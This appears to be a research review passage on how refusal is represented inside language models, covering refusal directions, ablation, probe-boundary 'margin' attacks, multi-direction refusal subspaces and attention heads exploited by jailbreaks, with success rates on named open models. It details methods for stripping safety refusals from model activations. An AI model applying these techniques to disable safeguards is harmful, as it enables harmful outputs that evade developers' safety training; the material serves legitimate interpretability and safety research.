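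In four pairs of chat and base models, Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, aligned strongly with the chat model's refusal direction even in the base model, which had never learned to refuse. The direction exists before a model can refuse, so it can't represent refusal alone, and safety training seems to have repurposed it.

Zhao and colleagues computed two mean-difference vectors, one for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and one for refusal at the last token of the template. They then followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness vector tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", as though the model judged the request harmful, while steering along the refusal vector still produced "No". The harmfulness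 vectors also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal vectors did, as one would expect if models refuse many kinds of request in much the same way.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extends this distinction to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, where the harm and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.16, which means they are nearly at right angles. That result is correlational, but the paper also includes causal evidence from Qwen2.5-14B, where steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the model's judgements. A similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared when the researchers controlled for steering strength.

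The vector that Arditi and colleagues use probably combines information about refusal and harm. They took it from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues find mostly refusal, but it is also present in base models, which suggests that it carries information about harm too. When asked which requests in a list it should accept and which it should reject, an edited Llama-3 8B sorted them just as the original did, though its reasons no longer made sense. At least some of the model's information about which requests are harmful had therefore survived the edit.

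### From one layer to the next

Arditi and colleagues compute a mean-difference vector at one layer but remove it at every layer, which makes sense only if the refusal direction stays roughly the same across layers. Winninger and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each layer of four small models and compared them in pairs. In the last third of the layers, the directions were almost identical (their cosine similarity approached 1), and probes trained on one layer also worked on others. Directions from earlier layers varied more.

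The four models had received different kinds of safety training, so the stability doesn't seem to depend on any one method. Some of it probably arises because layers only add to the residual stream, so a component that one layer adds along $r$ remains unless a later layer cancels it. High similarity therefore doesn't mean that each layer independently computes whether to refuse.

### Cost compared with a trained probe

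Computing a mean-difference vector takes one pass through the model for each prompt, then averaging and a subtraction. The method has no training settings, and the same prompts always give the same vector, whereas the probes in Winninger's follow-up post changed with their random starting points. Most of the work is choosing which candidate vector to use. Arditi and colleagues needed about five minutes to compute and select a direction for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and about an hour for the largest models. Winninger and colleagues report an average of 15 minutes to train probes on much smaller models, including a search over training settings. These times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the searches differed.

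Neither method needs examples of harmful answers, but fine-tuning does. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with answers, which removed refusal slightly more thoroughly than ablation had. The training took only about ten minutes, but they first had to generate and filter the answers.

The vector and the probe are often nearly the same. Winninger and colleagues found that the weights of their trained probes pointed in almost the same direction as $r$, with a bias close to zero. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* that the refusal direction itself defines a probe with weights $r$ and no bias, and that ablation moves every activation onto that probe's boundary.

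A separately trained probe may still classify the ablated activation as a refusal. The probe in the earlier example, with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a bias of $-1$, gives the ablated activation $(0, 4)$ a score of 1.4, or a refusal probability of about 80%. A mean-difference vector depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a trained probe's weights can also depend on how the activations spread around them.

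The single-direction result holds less well in newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) finds that removing one direction is no longer enough in Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more. Young reports that some, but not all, recent releases keep far more of their refusals than their predecessors did.

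## Why removing one direction often fails

Piras and colleagues tested the mean-difference ablation of Arditi and colleagues on 15 models, with harmful requests from HarmBench. It succeeded on 96% of requests with Ministral3-14B, but on only 1.8% with Llama-2 7B and 0.6% with GPT-OSS-20B. Neither size nor age explains the difference. Phi-4-15B is about as large as Ministral3-14B but also gave 0.6%, and the much newer Qwen3.5-9B gave 3.3%, almost as low as Llama-2, which dates from 2023.

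Removing one direction may fail because ablation moves activations the right way but not far enough. It may also fail because refusal depends on several directions, and removing one leaves the others in place. Both could be true, perhaps to different degrees in different models.

Test conditions also affect the results, as the system prompt did for the edited Llama-2 7B. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* reports that ablating one direction can fail completely on Llama 3.2 3B, while Piras and colleagues report 52% for the same model. Because tests of the same method differ this much, some of the low figures may be due to the test conditions rather than how the model represents refusal.

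### Ablation as a move to a boundary

For a probe with weights $w$ of length 1, the score $\phi(h) = w \cdot h + b$ is also the distance to the boundary, so the shortest move to the boundary is

$$h' = h - \phi(h)\, w$$

If the probe uses the refusal direction $r$ as its weights and has no bias ($w = r$, $b = 0$), the formula becomes $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$, which is directional ablation. Ablation is therefore the smallest change that brings an activation to this probe's boundary. Piras and colleagues note that DeepFool, an older attack on neural-network classifiers, uses the same calculation. They argue against stopping at the boundary, because the activation is only just out of the refusal region.

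In the running example, the ablated activation $(0, 4)$ lies on the boundary of the mean-difference probe. But the fitted probe, with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$, still gives it a score of 1.4, or a refusal probability of about 0.80. All of that score comes from the second entry, which ablation along $r = (1, 0)$ doesn't change.

An attack on the fitted probe would start from the original score of 3.8 and move $(3, 4)$ back by 3.8 units along $w$, to $(-0.04, 1.72)$. There the fitted probe's score is zero. To go further, the attack adds a margin $m$ to the length of the step:

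$$h' = h - (\phi(h) + m)\, w$$

With $m = 2$, the step is 5.8 units long and ends at $(-1.64, 0.52)$, where the score is $-2$ and the refusal probability is about 0.12. In general, a margin of $\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ brings the probe's predicted probability of compliance to $\gamma$, so 95% requires a margin of about 2.94. Piras and colleagues trained support vector machines, classifiers that don't fit probabilities, so these percentages are only a rough guide for their probes.

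The argument also depends on where zero lies. A probe without a bias puts its boundary through the origin, but the refusal and acceptance regions may not meet there. In the running example, the components along $r$ average 5 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is past the harmless average, so it doesn't stop too early along this direction.

If every activation in the example had a first entry 4 lower, the averages would be 1 and $-3$, with a midpoint of $-1$. Ablation would then move a typical harmful activation only from 1 to 0, which is still on the harmful side of the midpoint. Ablation can overshoot in one model and fall short in another, which might partly explain why success rates vary.

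Piras and colleagues' plots of Phi-4's activations fit this account. Ablation barely moves the activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones, as expected if the harmful prompts' activations had only a small component along $r$ to begin with. But the plots show positions along the main axis of variation in the data, which may differ from $r$.

### What a longer push achieves

Piras and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered, then pushed activations past the probes' boundaries. One version of their attack moves every token's activation to a chosen margin past the boundary. The other calculates the shift once, at the last token of the prompt, and adds the same shift to every token.

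The every-token version succeeded on an average of 88.3% of requests across the 15 models, 41 percentage points more than ablation. The single-shift version averaged 92.2%. The table compares the every-token version with ablation and with an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which removes seven directions but adds no margin.

| Model | One direction removed | Seven directions removed | Pushed past the boundary |
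|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-14B | 96.2% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4% | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 72.3% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 66.7% | 53.5% | 95.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | 35.8% | 22.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.3% | 10.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.8% | 59.1% | 87.4% |
| Phi-4-15B | 0.6% | 57.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6% | 52.2% | 86.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 47.3% | 63.0% | 88.3% |

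The longer push helps most where ablation fails, which is consistent with ablation stopping too early. A test on Phi-4 varied only the margin. With no margin, almost no requests succeeded, and the success rate rose steadily with the probe's confidence that the model would comply.

Piras and colleagues changed more than the margin. They also tested reduced versions of their method, tuning each one separately. Success fell when they replaced the trained probes with mean-difference probes, when they dropped the margin, and when they intervened at every layer instead of a selected range. The weakest version was generally the one that intervened at every layer with no margin. The layers and direction of the intervention therefore matter, as well as its size.

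Shifting the model's internal state too far can also cause failure. For ten models, the researchers ran the every-token version with the margins chosen for the single-shift version, which were often larger than its own. Average success fell from 87.9% to 64.2%. For Llama-2 7B it fell from 87.4% to 28.3%, while accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, dropped from 58.2% to 28.8%. The model had apparently become worse at answering questions in general, much as Chen and colleagues found when they steered too strongly.

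Even well-chosen margins lower benchmark scores. Averaged over the 15 models, the every-token version lowered scores by 3.5 points on MMLU, 3.9 on ARC and 6.0 on TruthfulQA. The single-shift version lowered them by 4.9, 6.4 and 7.8 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost more than 11 points on MMLU under either version. The ablated models of Arditi and colleagues lost much less. An attacker can switch the steering off for ordinary tasks, but has to use the weakened model to get a harmful answer.

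The attack also worked on prompts unlike those used to tune it. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes role-play and indirect requests, the single-shift version had an average success rate of 92.4% across 13 models, compared with 57.9% for ablation. On Italian and Chinese prompts, its success rate was a little over 50%, compared with 16% to 18% for ablation. Ablation of Phi-4 succeeded on 52.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts but only 0.6% of the HarmBench prompts. The role-play may have contributed to the higher score, but a low score on one benchmark doesn't show that a model resists ablation in general.

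### Different refusals, different directions

Subtracting the harmless group's average from the harmful group's gives only one direction. Once ablation removes that direction, the two averages are equal, so subtracting again gives zero. But the categories within the harmful group may still have different averages.

Suppose activations average $(0, 0)$ on harmless prompts, $(4, 2)$ on requests about weapons and $(4, -2)$ on requests about fraud. With equal numbers of each type of harmful request, the mean-difference vector is $(4, 0)$. Ablating this direction leaves the weapons requests around $(0, 2)$ and the fraud requests around $(0, -2)$. The second entry still separates both from harmless prompts, so later layers could still use it to produce a refusal.

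Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed mean-difference vectors for 11 categories of prompt in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included crime, hate speech, requests too vague to answer, requests beyond a model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The vectors for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

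Removing the direction for one category usually had little effect on a shared set of refused prompts. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14.1% of refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1% in Gemma, 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama-3.

Refusals have different directions, but an attacker doesn't necessarily have to remove them all. Removing one direction stopped most refusals when the prompts used to find it were varied enough, and some failures of ablation may be due to a narrow choice of prompts. However, the test counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, so it doesn't show how many answers were harmful. Joad and colleagues write that removing their safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with that direction's score of 1.8% to 14.1% on the common set.

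The same researchers added each direction instead of removing it, and found that nearly all of them made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, though the style of refusal varied. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths reported, most refusal rates were close to 100%, which could hide differences between the directions.

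Joad and colleagues also analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders and found that some refusal features were common to all the categories, while others appeared in only one or a few. Each category's direction may therefore be a different mixture of largely the same features, which would explain why a mixed direction works so broadly.

*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* tested removing several directions in the Qwen3 family. It sorted about 1,200 harmful prompts into 74 topics and computed mean-difference vectors by topic, which had cosine similarities of around 0.3. Removing several directions reduced refusals even in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where removing one wasn't enough. Larger models needed more directions removed.

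Because all the models belong to one family, size is a more plausible cause here than in comparisons between models from different developers. But each extra direction also makes the total change to the activations larger, and the experiment doesn't control for that, so a larger change along the first direction alone might have worked too. MMLU scores fell noticeably only in the 14-billion-parameter model, but the test used only 100 questions and could easily miss a drop of several points.

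### Finding further directions with probes

Iterative nullspace projection finds further directions without sorting prompts by topic. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applies the method to refusal and finds 22 directions. As the researchers used more of these directions to suppress refusal, the model kept refusing some categories of harmful request for longer than others.

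The number 22 probably overstates how many separate things the model represents. Removing a mean-difference vector closes the whole gap between the centres of the two groups. A trained probe usually points somewhat elsewhere, and removing its direction closes only part of the gap. In the running example, the centres $(5, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$ differ by $(4, 0)$. Removing the fitted probe's direction leaves

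$$(4, 0) - 3.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (1.44, -1.92)$$

which has length 2.4. The next probe can pick up this remainder even though the two groups originally differed along a single line. The differences between categories are better evidence for several directions than the count is.

How far a probe departs from the mean difference depends on how the activations spread. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares the two in a model that refuses questions it can't answer. Their cosine similarity was only 0.46, an angle of about 63 degrees. The probe's direction came close to

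$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ is the average activation for refusals, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average for wrong answers and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary around their averages. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Most of the mean-difference vector's length lay in the plane where the activations varied most, which makes it less useful for separating individual prompts.

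### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on the model's replies. They describe refusal with a concept cone, which contains every mixture of a few basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ with weights that are zero or positive:

$$C = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

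With the basis directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(-1, 0)$. The weights can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would make refusal less likely.

A replication in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* shows that the search has three aims. Removing the basis directions should make the model answer harmful requests, adding directions from the basis should make it refuse harmless ones, and removal should leave its replies to harmless requests unchanged. Arditi and colleagues used much the same tests to choose among vectors they had already computed. Wollschläger and colleagues use them to adjust the directions, so they can find directions that subtracting averages would never give.

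Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that intervening on one such direction can alter the effect of another, according to Young. Later layers process the whole activation, so removing its component along one direction early on can change their output along the other. Two perpendicular directions could therefore be two ways of disturbing the same mechanism.

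Many directions can control refusal when the cone has several dimensions, but Young points out that an attack doesn't necessarily have to remove them all. In Llama-3-8B, Young notes, one dominant direction governs refusal, while smaller ones, such as a direction for role-play, only adjust it. Removing each additional direction also reduces the model's capacity somewhat.

Piras and colleagues removed the most effective single direction found by the cone method and averaged 25.6% over the 15 models, compared with 47.3% for mean-difference ablation. They removed one direction and not the whole cone, so the test is weak evidence on whether refusal has several dimensions. But it does show that a direction optimised for its effect doesn't always work better than a mean-difference direction.

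### Recognising harm and refusing it

Refusal may also have several directions because it happens in several steps. The separate directions that Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness and refusal suggest this. If the model first represents a request as harmful and then produces a refusal, removing the refusal direction leaves the harmfulness representation intact, and later layers might use it to restore the refusal.

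In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) examined cases where a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse. They gave three models harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages, and sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. In the first three tiers, probes separated translated harmful prompts from harmless ones with scores of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet across four kinds of translation and rewriting, Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 80% in the first tier to 31% in the third.

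Ifebi and colleagues suggest that a model refuses only when the component along its refusal direction passes a threshold:

$$r \cdot h > \tau$$

In the third tier, they argue, harmful prompts leave traces that a probe can detect but that often fall short of the threshold $\tau$. This supports separating harm from refusal. It also fits the idea that ablation stops too early. Ablation sets the component to zero, but $\tau$ needn't be zero, and if it were below zero in some model, ablation alone would never be enough. These findings are correlational, however, and a probe may respond to particular words instead of harm.

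In *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, Zhang and Sun (2026) tried to disable both steps by removing a "refusal execution" component from the activation and then subtracting a "harm detection" vector. The table gives their results for Llama-2 7B with its official template.

| Intervention | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal component only | 1.3% | 73.0% | 0.369 |
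| Harm vector only | 11.3% | 35.0% | 0.115 |
| Both | 96.0% | 92.0% | 0.750 |

Zhang and Sun conclude that acting on a single direction is ineffective. The AdvBench results support this, but on HarmBench the refusal component alone accounts for most of the effect. Anyone who explains the results by two separate steps would have to show why the second step matters so much less on HarmBench.

The data also don't fully support the vectors' labels. Both vectors come from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. For one vector, each harmful prompt is paired with a closely matched harmless one, and for the other, the harmless prompts are on unrelated subjects. Neither comparison uses harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses, which are the cases Zhao and colleagues used to separate harmfulness from refusal.

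Another of their results suggests that the two vectors overlap. Let $r$ be the refusal vector, $g$ the harm vector, both of length 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the strengths of the two interventions. Removing the refusal component and then subtracting the harm vector gives

$$h - \alpha (r \cdot h)\, r - \beta g$$

Reversing the order adds the term $\alpha\beta\,(r \cdot g)\, r$, which is zero if the vectors are at right angles. Zhang and Sun report that reversing the order cut success to 2.11%, so the vectors can't be at right angles unless their code differs from the formula. The overlap may be small, with high strengths magnifying its effect.

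At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, the formula removes the refusal component exactly, but above 1 it reverses the component's sign. Zhang and Sun tested strengths well above 1, so their method may succeed partly because it pushes past the boundary, not only because it uses a second direction.

### Why the number of directions might vary

Training could affect how many directions refusal depends on. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a small OLMo-2 model and traced the concentration of refusal in a few directions to repetitive openings in the refusals used for training. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the final activations of all harmful prompts towards that token's vector. More varied openings push the activations in more varied directions.

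To measure the spread, Labunets uses stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with one row per prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a table is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along the strongest single direction. If all rows point the same way, the stable rank is 1. If they spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, it is 4. For a table that records only which token opens each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so four equally common openings also give 4.

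In the experiments, when refusal openings were more varied, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank and ablating a single direction worked less well. If the same holds for larger models, developers' habits in writing refusals could explain some of the differences in how well ablation works on them. But Llama-2 7B fits this pattern poorly. Qi and colleagues found that nearly all its refusals open with the same stock phrases, yet ablation almost always failed on it in Piras and colleagues' test. Its replies may be less varied than its training data, but repetitive output evidently doesn't guarantee that ablation will work.

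### Separating the two explanations

The worked example shows how both explanations can be correct. After ablation, $(0, 4)$ is 1.4 units short of the fitted probe's boundary. The move stopped too early because ablation ignored the direction of the second entry, which still counts towards refusal. Pushing along the fitted probe's weights fixes both problems, since it changes both entries and the attacker can choose how far to push.

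The success of Piras and colleagues' attack doesn't rule out that refusal depends on several directions. Their attack differed from ablation in its direction, layers and stopping point. It used one direction at each layer, but these directions can differ between layers, and together they may cover much of a larger refusal subspace. This may also be why the attack succeeded on 87% of requests with GPT-OSS-20B, a model in which *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found no single controlling direction.

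The explanations predict different results. If ablation only stops too early, a longer push along one direction should work for every category of request, and removing more directions without a margin should add little. If the additional directions matter in their own right, the model should keep refusing some categories however long the push, until its text breaks down. Removing enough directions should then work even without a margin.

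Removing one direction could fail because it misses other directions or because it stops too early, and the evidence for each explanation varies by model. For Llama-2 7B, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B, removing seven directions without a margin raised success from under 2% to between 52% and 59%, so one direction clearly misses something in these models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same method reached only 10%, while pushing past the boundary reached 92%. Removing seven directions did worse than removing one in 5 of the 15 models. Pushing past the boundary did better than both in all 15, so stopping too early, along a direction that wasn't the best one, is the stronger explanation overall.

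Piras and colleagues tested one direction per layer with a margin and seven directions without one, but not several directions with a margin. A better experiment would vary the number of directions and the margin independently while keeping the models, layers, requests and judge the same. It would start from the original mean-difference vector and correct for the position of zero. It would also compare changes of equal total size, include random directions as a control, and report results by category and on harmless tasks.

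If a longer push along the original vector were enough to stop Llama-2 7B and GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, the extra directions would be unnecessary for those models. If the models still refused some categories of request after every such push that left the text coherent, but stopped refusing them once the extra directions were removed, those directions would have to contribute to refusal independently.

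## Attention heads that carry refusal

Only attention heads can bring information about the harmful words to the last token of the prompt, so they are a natural place to look for the source of refusal. One group of researchers overturned most of Llama-3-8B's refusals by changing eight of its 1,024 heads. Another group switched off twenty, and the model refused almost exactly as before.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

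For each token, a head first assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one. It then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write the head's output at token $i$, leaving out normalisation, as

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight it receives, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The weights add up to 1, so one token's weight can increase only if others decrease.

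The head's contribution to refusal is the component of its output along the refusal direction, $r \cdot o_i$. Suppose the head adds 5 units along $r$ when all its attention is on the word "hack", and nothing when it attends only to other words. With 80% of its attention on "hack", it writes 4 units. If that drops to 10%, it writes 0.5, even though $W_{OV}$ hasn't changed.

The output can also become negative. If the other 90% of the attention goes to text that contributes $-2$ units, the head writes $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1.3$. Switching the head off would give 0, so misdirecting its attention can weaken refusal more than removing it does.

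### How researchers find safety heads

The simplest test is to switch a head off, by replacing its output with zeros, and see whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced a score for this purpose. *SafeSeek* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{Ships}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max\big(0,\; P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - P(\text{refusal} \mid x, h \text{ off})\big)$$

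where $D$ is a set of harmful prompts. If switching a head off lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.80 on one prompt and raises it on another, the score is the average of 0.15 and 0, or 0.075. A companion algorithm builds up a set of heads one at a time, always adding the head that raises the combined score most. This can catch some heads that have backups, but a greedy search may still miss two heads that matter only when both are off.

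Other researchers switch heads off but measure different effects. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next words. *Depth Charge* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a safety classifier loses on the altered model's activations.

Patching leaves the head on but gives it the output it produced in a different run. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, compare a prompt that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. They copy one head's output from one run into the other and score the head by

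$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of next-word probabilities is from another. The formula makes sense if the patch puts a head's output from the refused run into the jailbreak run, since a high score then means that the head brings the model back towards refusing. Deng and colleagues describe the patch the other way round. In that case a head with no effect would get a high score, so the description is probably a slip.

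A third method needs no altered runs. The model scores each possible first word by taking the dot product of the final activation and a vector $u$ for that word. Because the activation is a sum that includes each head's output $o$, a head's direct effect on the score for "I" is $u \cdot o$, again leaving out normalisation. Arditi and colleagues do the same calculation with the refusal direction in place of $u$. One run is enough to measure every head, but the method understates the role of a head that detects a harmful word early and contributes to the refusal through a later head.

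Yin and colleagues try to measure how much such heads contribute by tracing the refusal direction backwards from the middle of the model through the heads of earlier layers. Their published algorithm counts only routes that pass through a head in every layer in between. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the most direct route, in which a head's output stays in the residual stream.

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, use only attention weights to rank heads, by the share of attention that goes to the system prompt while the model writes its reply. The system prompt comes first in the input, and many heads in language models put much of their attention on the first few tokens regardless of content. A high rank could therefore reflect token position and have nothing to do with safety.

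The methods pick out different heads, as expected from how they work. Switching off one head at a time misses heads whose role others can take over, and measuring a head's direct effect on the output misses heads that work through later layers. Patching finds heads that act differently on two particular prompts, which may include heads that promote a harmful answer. A test based on all next-word probabilities can also pick up heads that the model needs for grammar. In the same Llama-2 chat model, Yin and colleagues identified heads at quite different depths from those Deng and colleagues found.

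Which heads carry refusal also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues find that models fine-tuned from the same base model have overlapping safety heads, which suggests that pretraining partly determines which heads safety training uses. There is less reason to expect overlap between model families.

### Attention diversion

An adversarial suffix can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the harmful words. Arditi and colleagues looked for this effect in a small Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful instructions with an adversarial suffix, with random suffixes and with no suffix, and examined the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction.

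Normally these heads attended mostly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, much of their attention moved to the suffix, and their output along the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random suffixes had much less effect, so the extra length can't explain the change.

Srivastava and Panda show why the choice of added text matters. A head computes a match score for every token, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. If $Z$ is the total for the original tokens and $Z_{\text{added}}$ the total for the new ones, the attention left for any group of original tokens is

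$$A' = A \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + Z_{\text{added}}}$$

Suppose the harmful words receive 60% of a head's attention and $Z = 10$. Added text with a total of 1 lowers their share to about 55%, while a total of 30 lowers it to 15%. Any added text takes some attention, but it must match the head closely to take most of it. The formula assumes that the original match scores stay the same, which is only roughly true after the first layer, because the added text also changes the activations that later heads use.

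Arditi and colleagues observed the heads without intervening on them. Their result shows that the heads' attention shifts away when an attack succeeds, but not that the attack would fail if the attention stayed in place.

Yin and colleagues looked at more attacks, including adversarial suffixes, prompts written by another language model and prompts padded with many example answers. They kept only the attempts, out of about 10,000, where the model refused the plain request and answered the attack version. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. Some heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. The attacks suppressed 21 of these heads in Llama-3 and 20 in Llama-2, while another 17 in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2 responded more strongly under attack.

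To find the cause, the researchers split each head's output into contributions from the harmful request and from the text that the attack had added. The harmful request contributed about equally to both kinds of head. The added text lowered the output of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the output of the other heads by about the same amount. The opposite signs partly result from the method, since the researchers had sorted the heads by how they responded to attacks. Still, the split shows that the difference comes from the added text. It also suggests that this text both dilutes attention and gives some heads content that counts against refusal, as in the example with $-1.3$ units.

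Under attack, the middle-layer heads' average activity along the refusal direction was still 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Yin and colleagues attribute much of this to the heads that stay active under attack. But suppressing those heads lowered the activity by only 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so other parts of the model must sustain most of it. The measure also ignores signs, so it counts a head pushing strongly against refusal as active and can't show how much of the push towards refusal is left.

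### Refusal heads and continuation heads

A model trained to predict text tends to continue whatever text it is given, and safety training has to overcome this tendency. Deng and colleagues studied a jailbreak that exploits this tendency by placing an invitation to continue outside the user's turn, where the model treats it less like part of a request. They used patching to find influential heads, then switched off each of the top ten during the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if the model complied more often without it, and a continuation head if the model complied less often.

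They then multiplied the heads' outputs to strengthen them. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered.

| Requests | No change | Three safety heads strengthened | Three continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Strengthening a single continuation head raised the jailbreak's success rate on AdvBench to 53.9%. This is good evidence that the two groups have opposite effects, at least for this jailbreak. A control with random heads supports this: combining both adjustments as a defence cut success on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11%, but with random heads it fell only to 24%. However, replies were cut off after 32 tokens, so the judging covered how each answer began, not whether it became useful.

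Safety heads also seem to do different jobs in different models. Following Zhao and colleagues, Deng and colleagues tested whether a model recognises harm separately from whether it refuses. They added a question that reversed the usual answers, so that the model should accept a harmful request and decline a harmless one. With its safety heads turned off, Llama-2 identified 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89.0%, which suggests that these heads help it recognise harm.

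In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the safety heads changed nothing, and the model still identified 97.1%. Strengthening them lowered the figure to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that Qwen's safety heads produce the refusal itself, which then overrides the reversed answer. Strengthening the heads that much might also have damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction. The results on harmless requests can't rule this out, because refusal was already the correct answer to them.

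### Attacks on a few heads and on many

Yin and colleagues report the most striking effect from altering a few heads. They took plain harmful requests, which the models almost never answered, and altered the heads that real attacks suppress. With eight heads altered, Llama-3-8B answered 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2-7B answered 81.6%. With all the suppressed heads altered, the figures were 99.5% and 83.7%. Altering the same number of random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%.

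The researchers subtracted from each head's output a vector that represents its contribution to refusal. They call this ablation, but it is steering applied to single heads, because the subtraction can take the contribution below zero instead of just removing it. The random heads used as a control may have been changed less, since the vectors differ between heads and the researchers don't report giving them equal lengths. Even so, the gap between 4% and 95% is too wide to dismiss easily. The example replies stayed coherent, but the researchers ran no benchmarks of general ability on the altered models.

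*Depth Charge* also steers head outputs. Wu and colleagues rank heads by how much a safety classifier depends on them, then push the chosen heads' outputs just far enough to make the classifier label the request safe. On three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they report success on 81% to 91% of requests, compared with 1% to 29% without an attack. The probe-based method of Xu and colleagues reached 55% to 85% in the same tests.

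Wu and colleagues' attack needed roughly half the heads or more to approach its best success rates, so their results don't support their conclusion that changing a minimal subset is enough. The choice of heads mattered little. When they chose heads by how accurately a probe could detect harm from each one, success was at most 7 percentage points lower than with their own method, and in one of six comparisons it was slightly higher. Two methods that each pick half the heads will share many of them by chance. A comparison with random heads would show whether the ranking helps at all, but their main results don't include one.

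Pramanik and colleagues change only ten heads, choosing them again for each prompt and each attempt. They switch these heads off and add a random vector orthogonal to every output those heads could produce. The attack makes up to ten attempts and stops when one succeeds. Across three models and four benchmarks, the success rate ranged from 86% to 99% with GPT-4o as judge and from 80% to 96% with GPT-5.

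The controls suggest that the choice of heads explains little of the method's success. On Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the full method succeeded on 96.8% of AdvBench requests according to GPT-4o, and a version with random heads succeeded on 81.4%. Switching heads off without adding a vector gave 87.9%, and adding a vector without switching heads off gave 89.5%. No control gave an unaltered model the same number of attempts. Retries and general disruption of the model may each account for part of the success.

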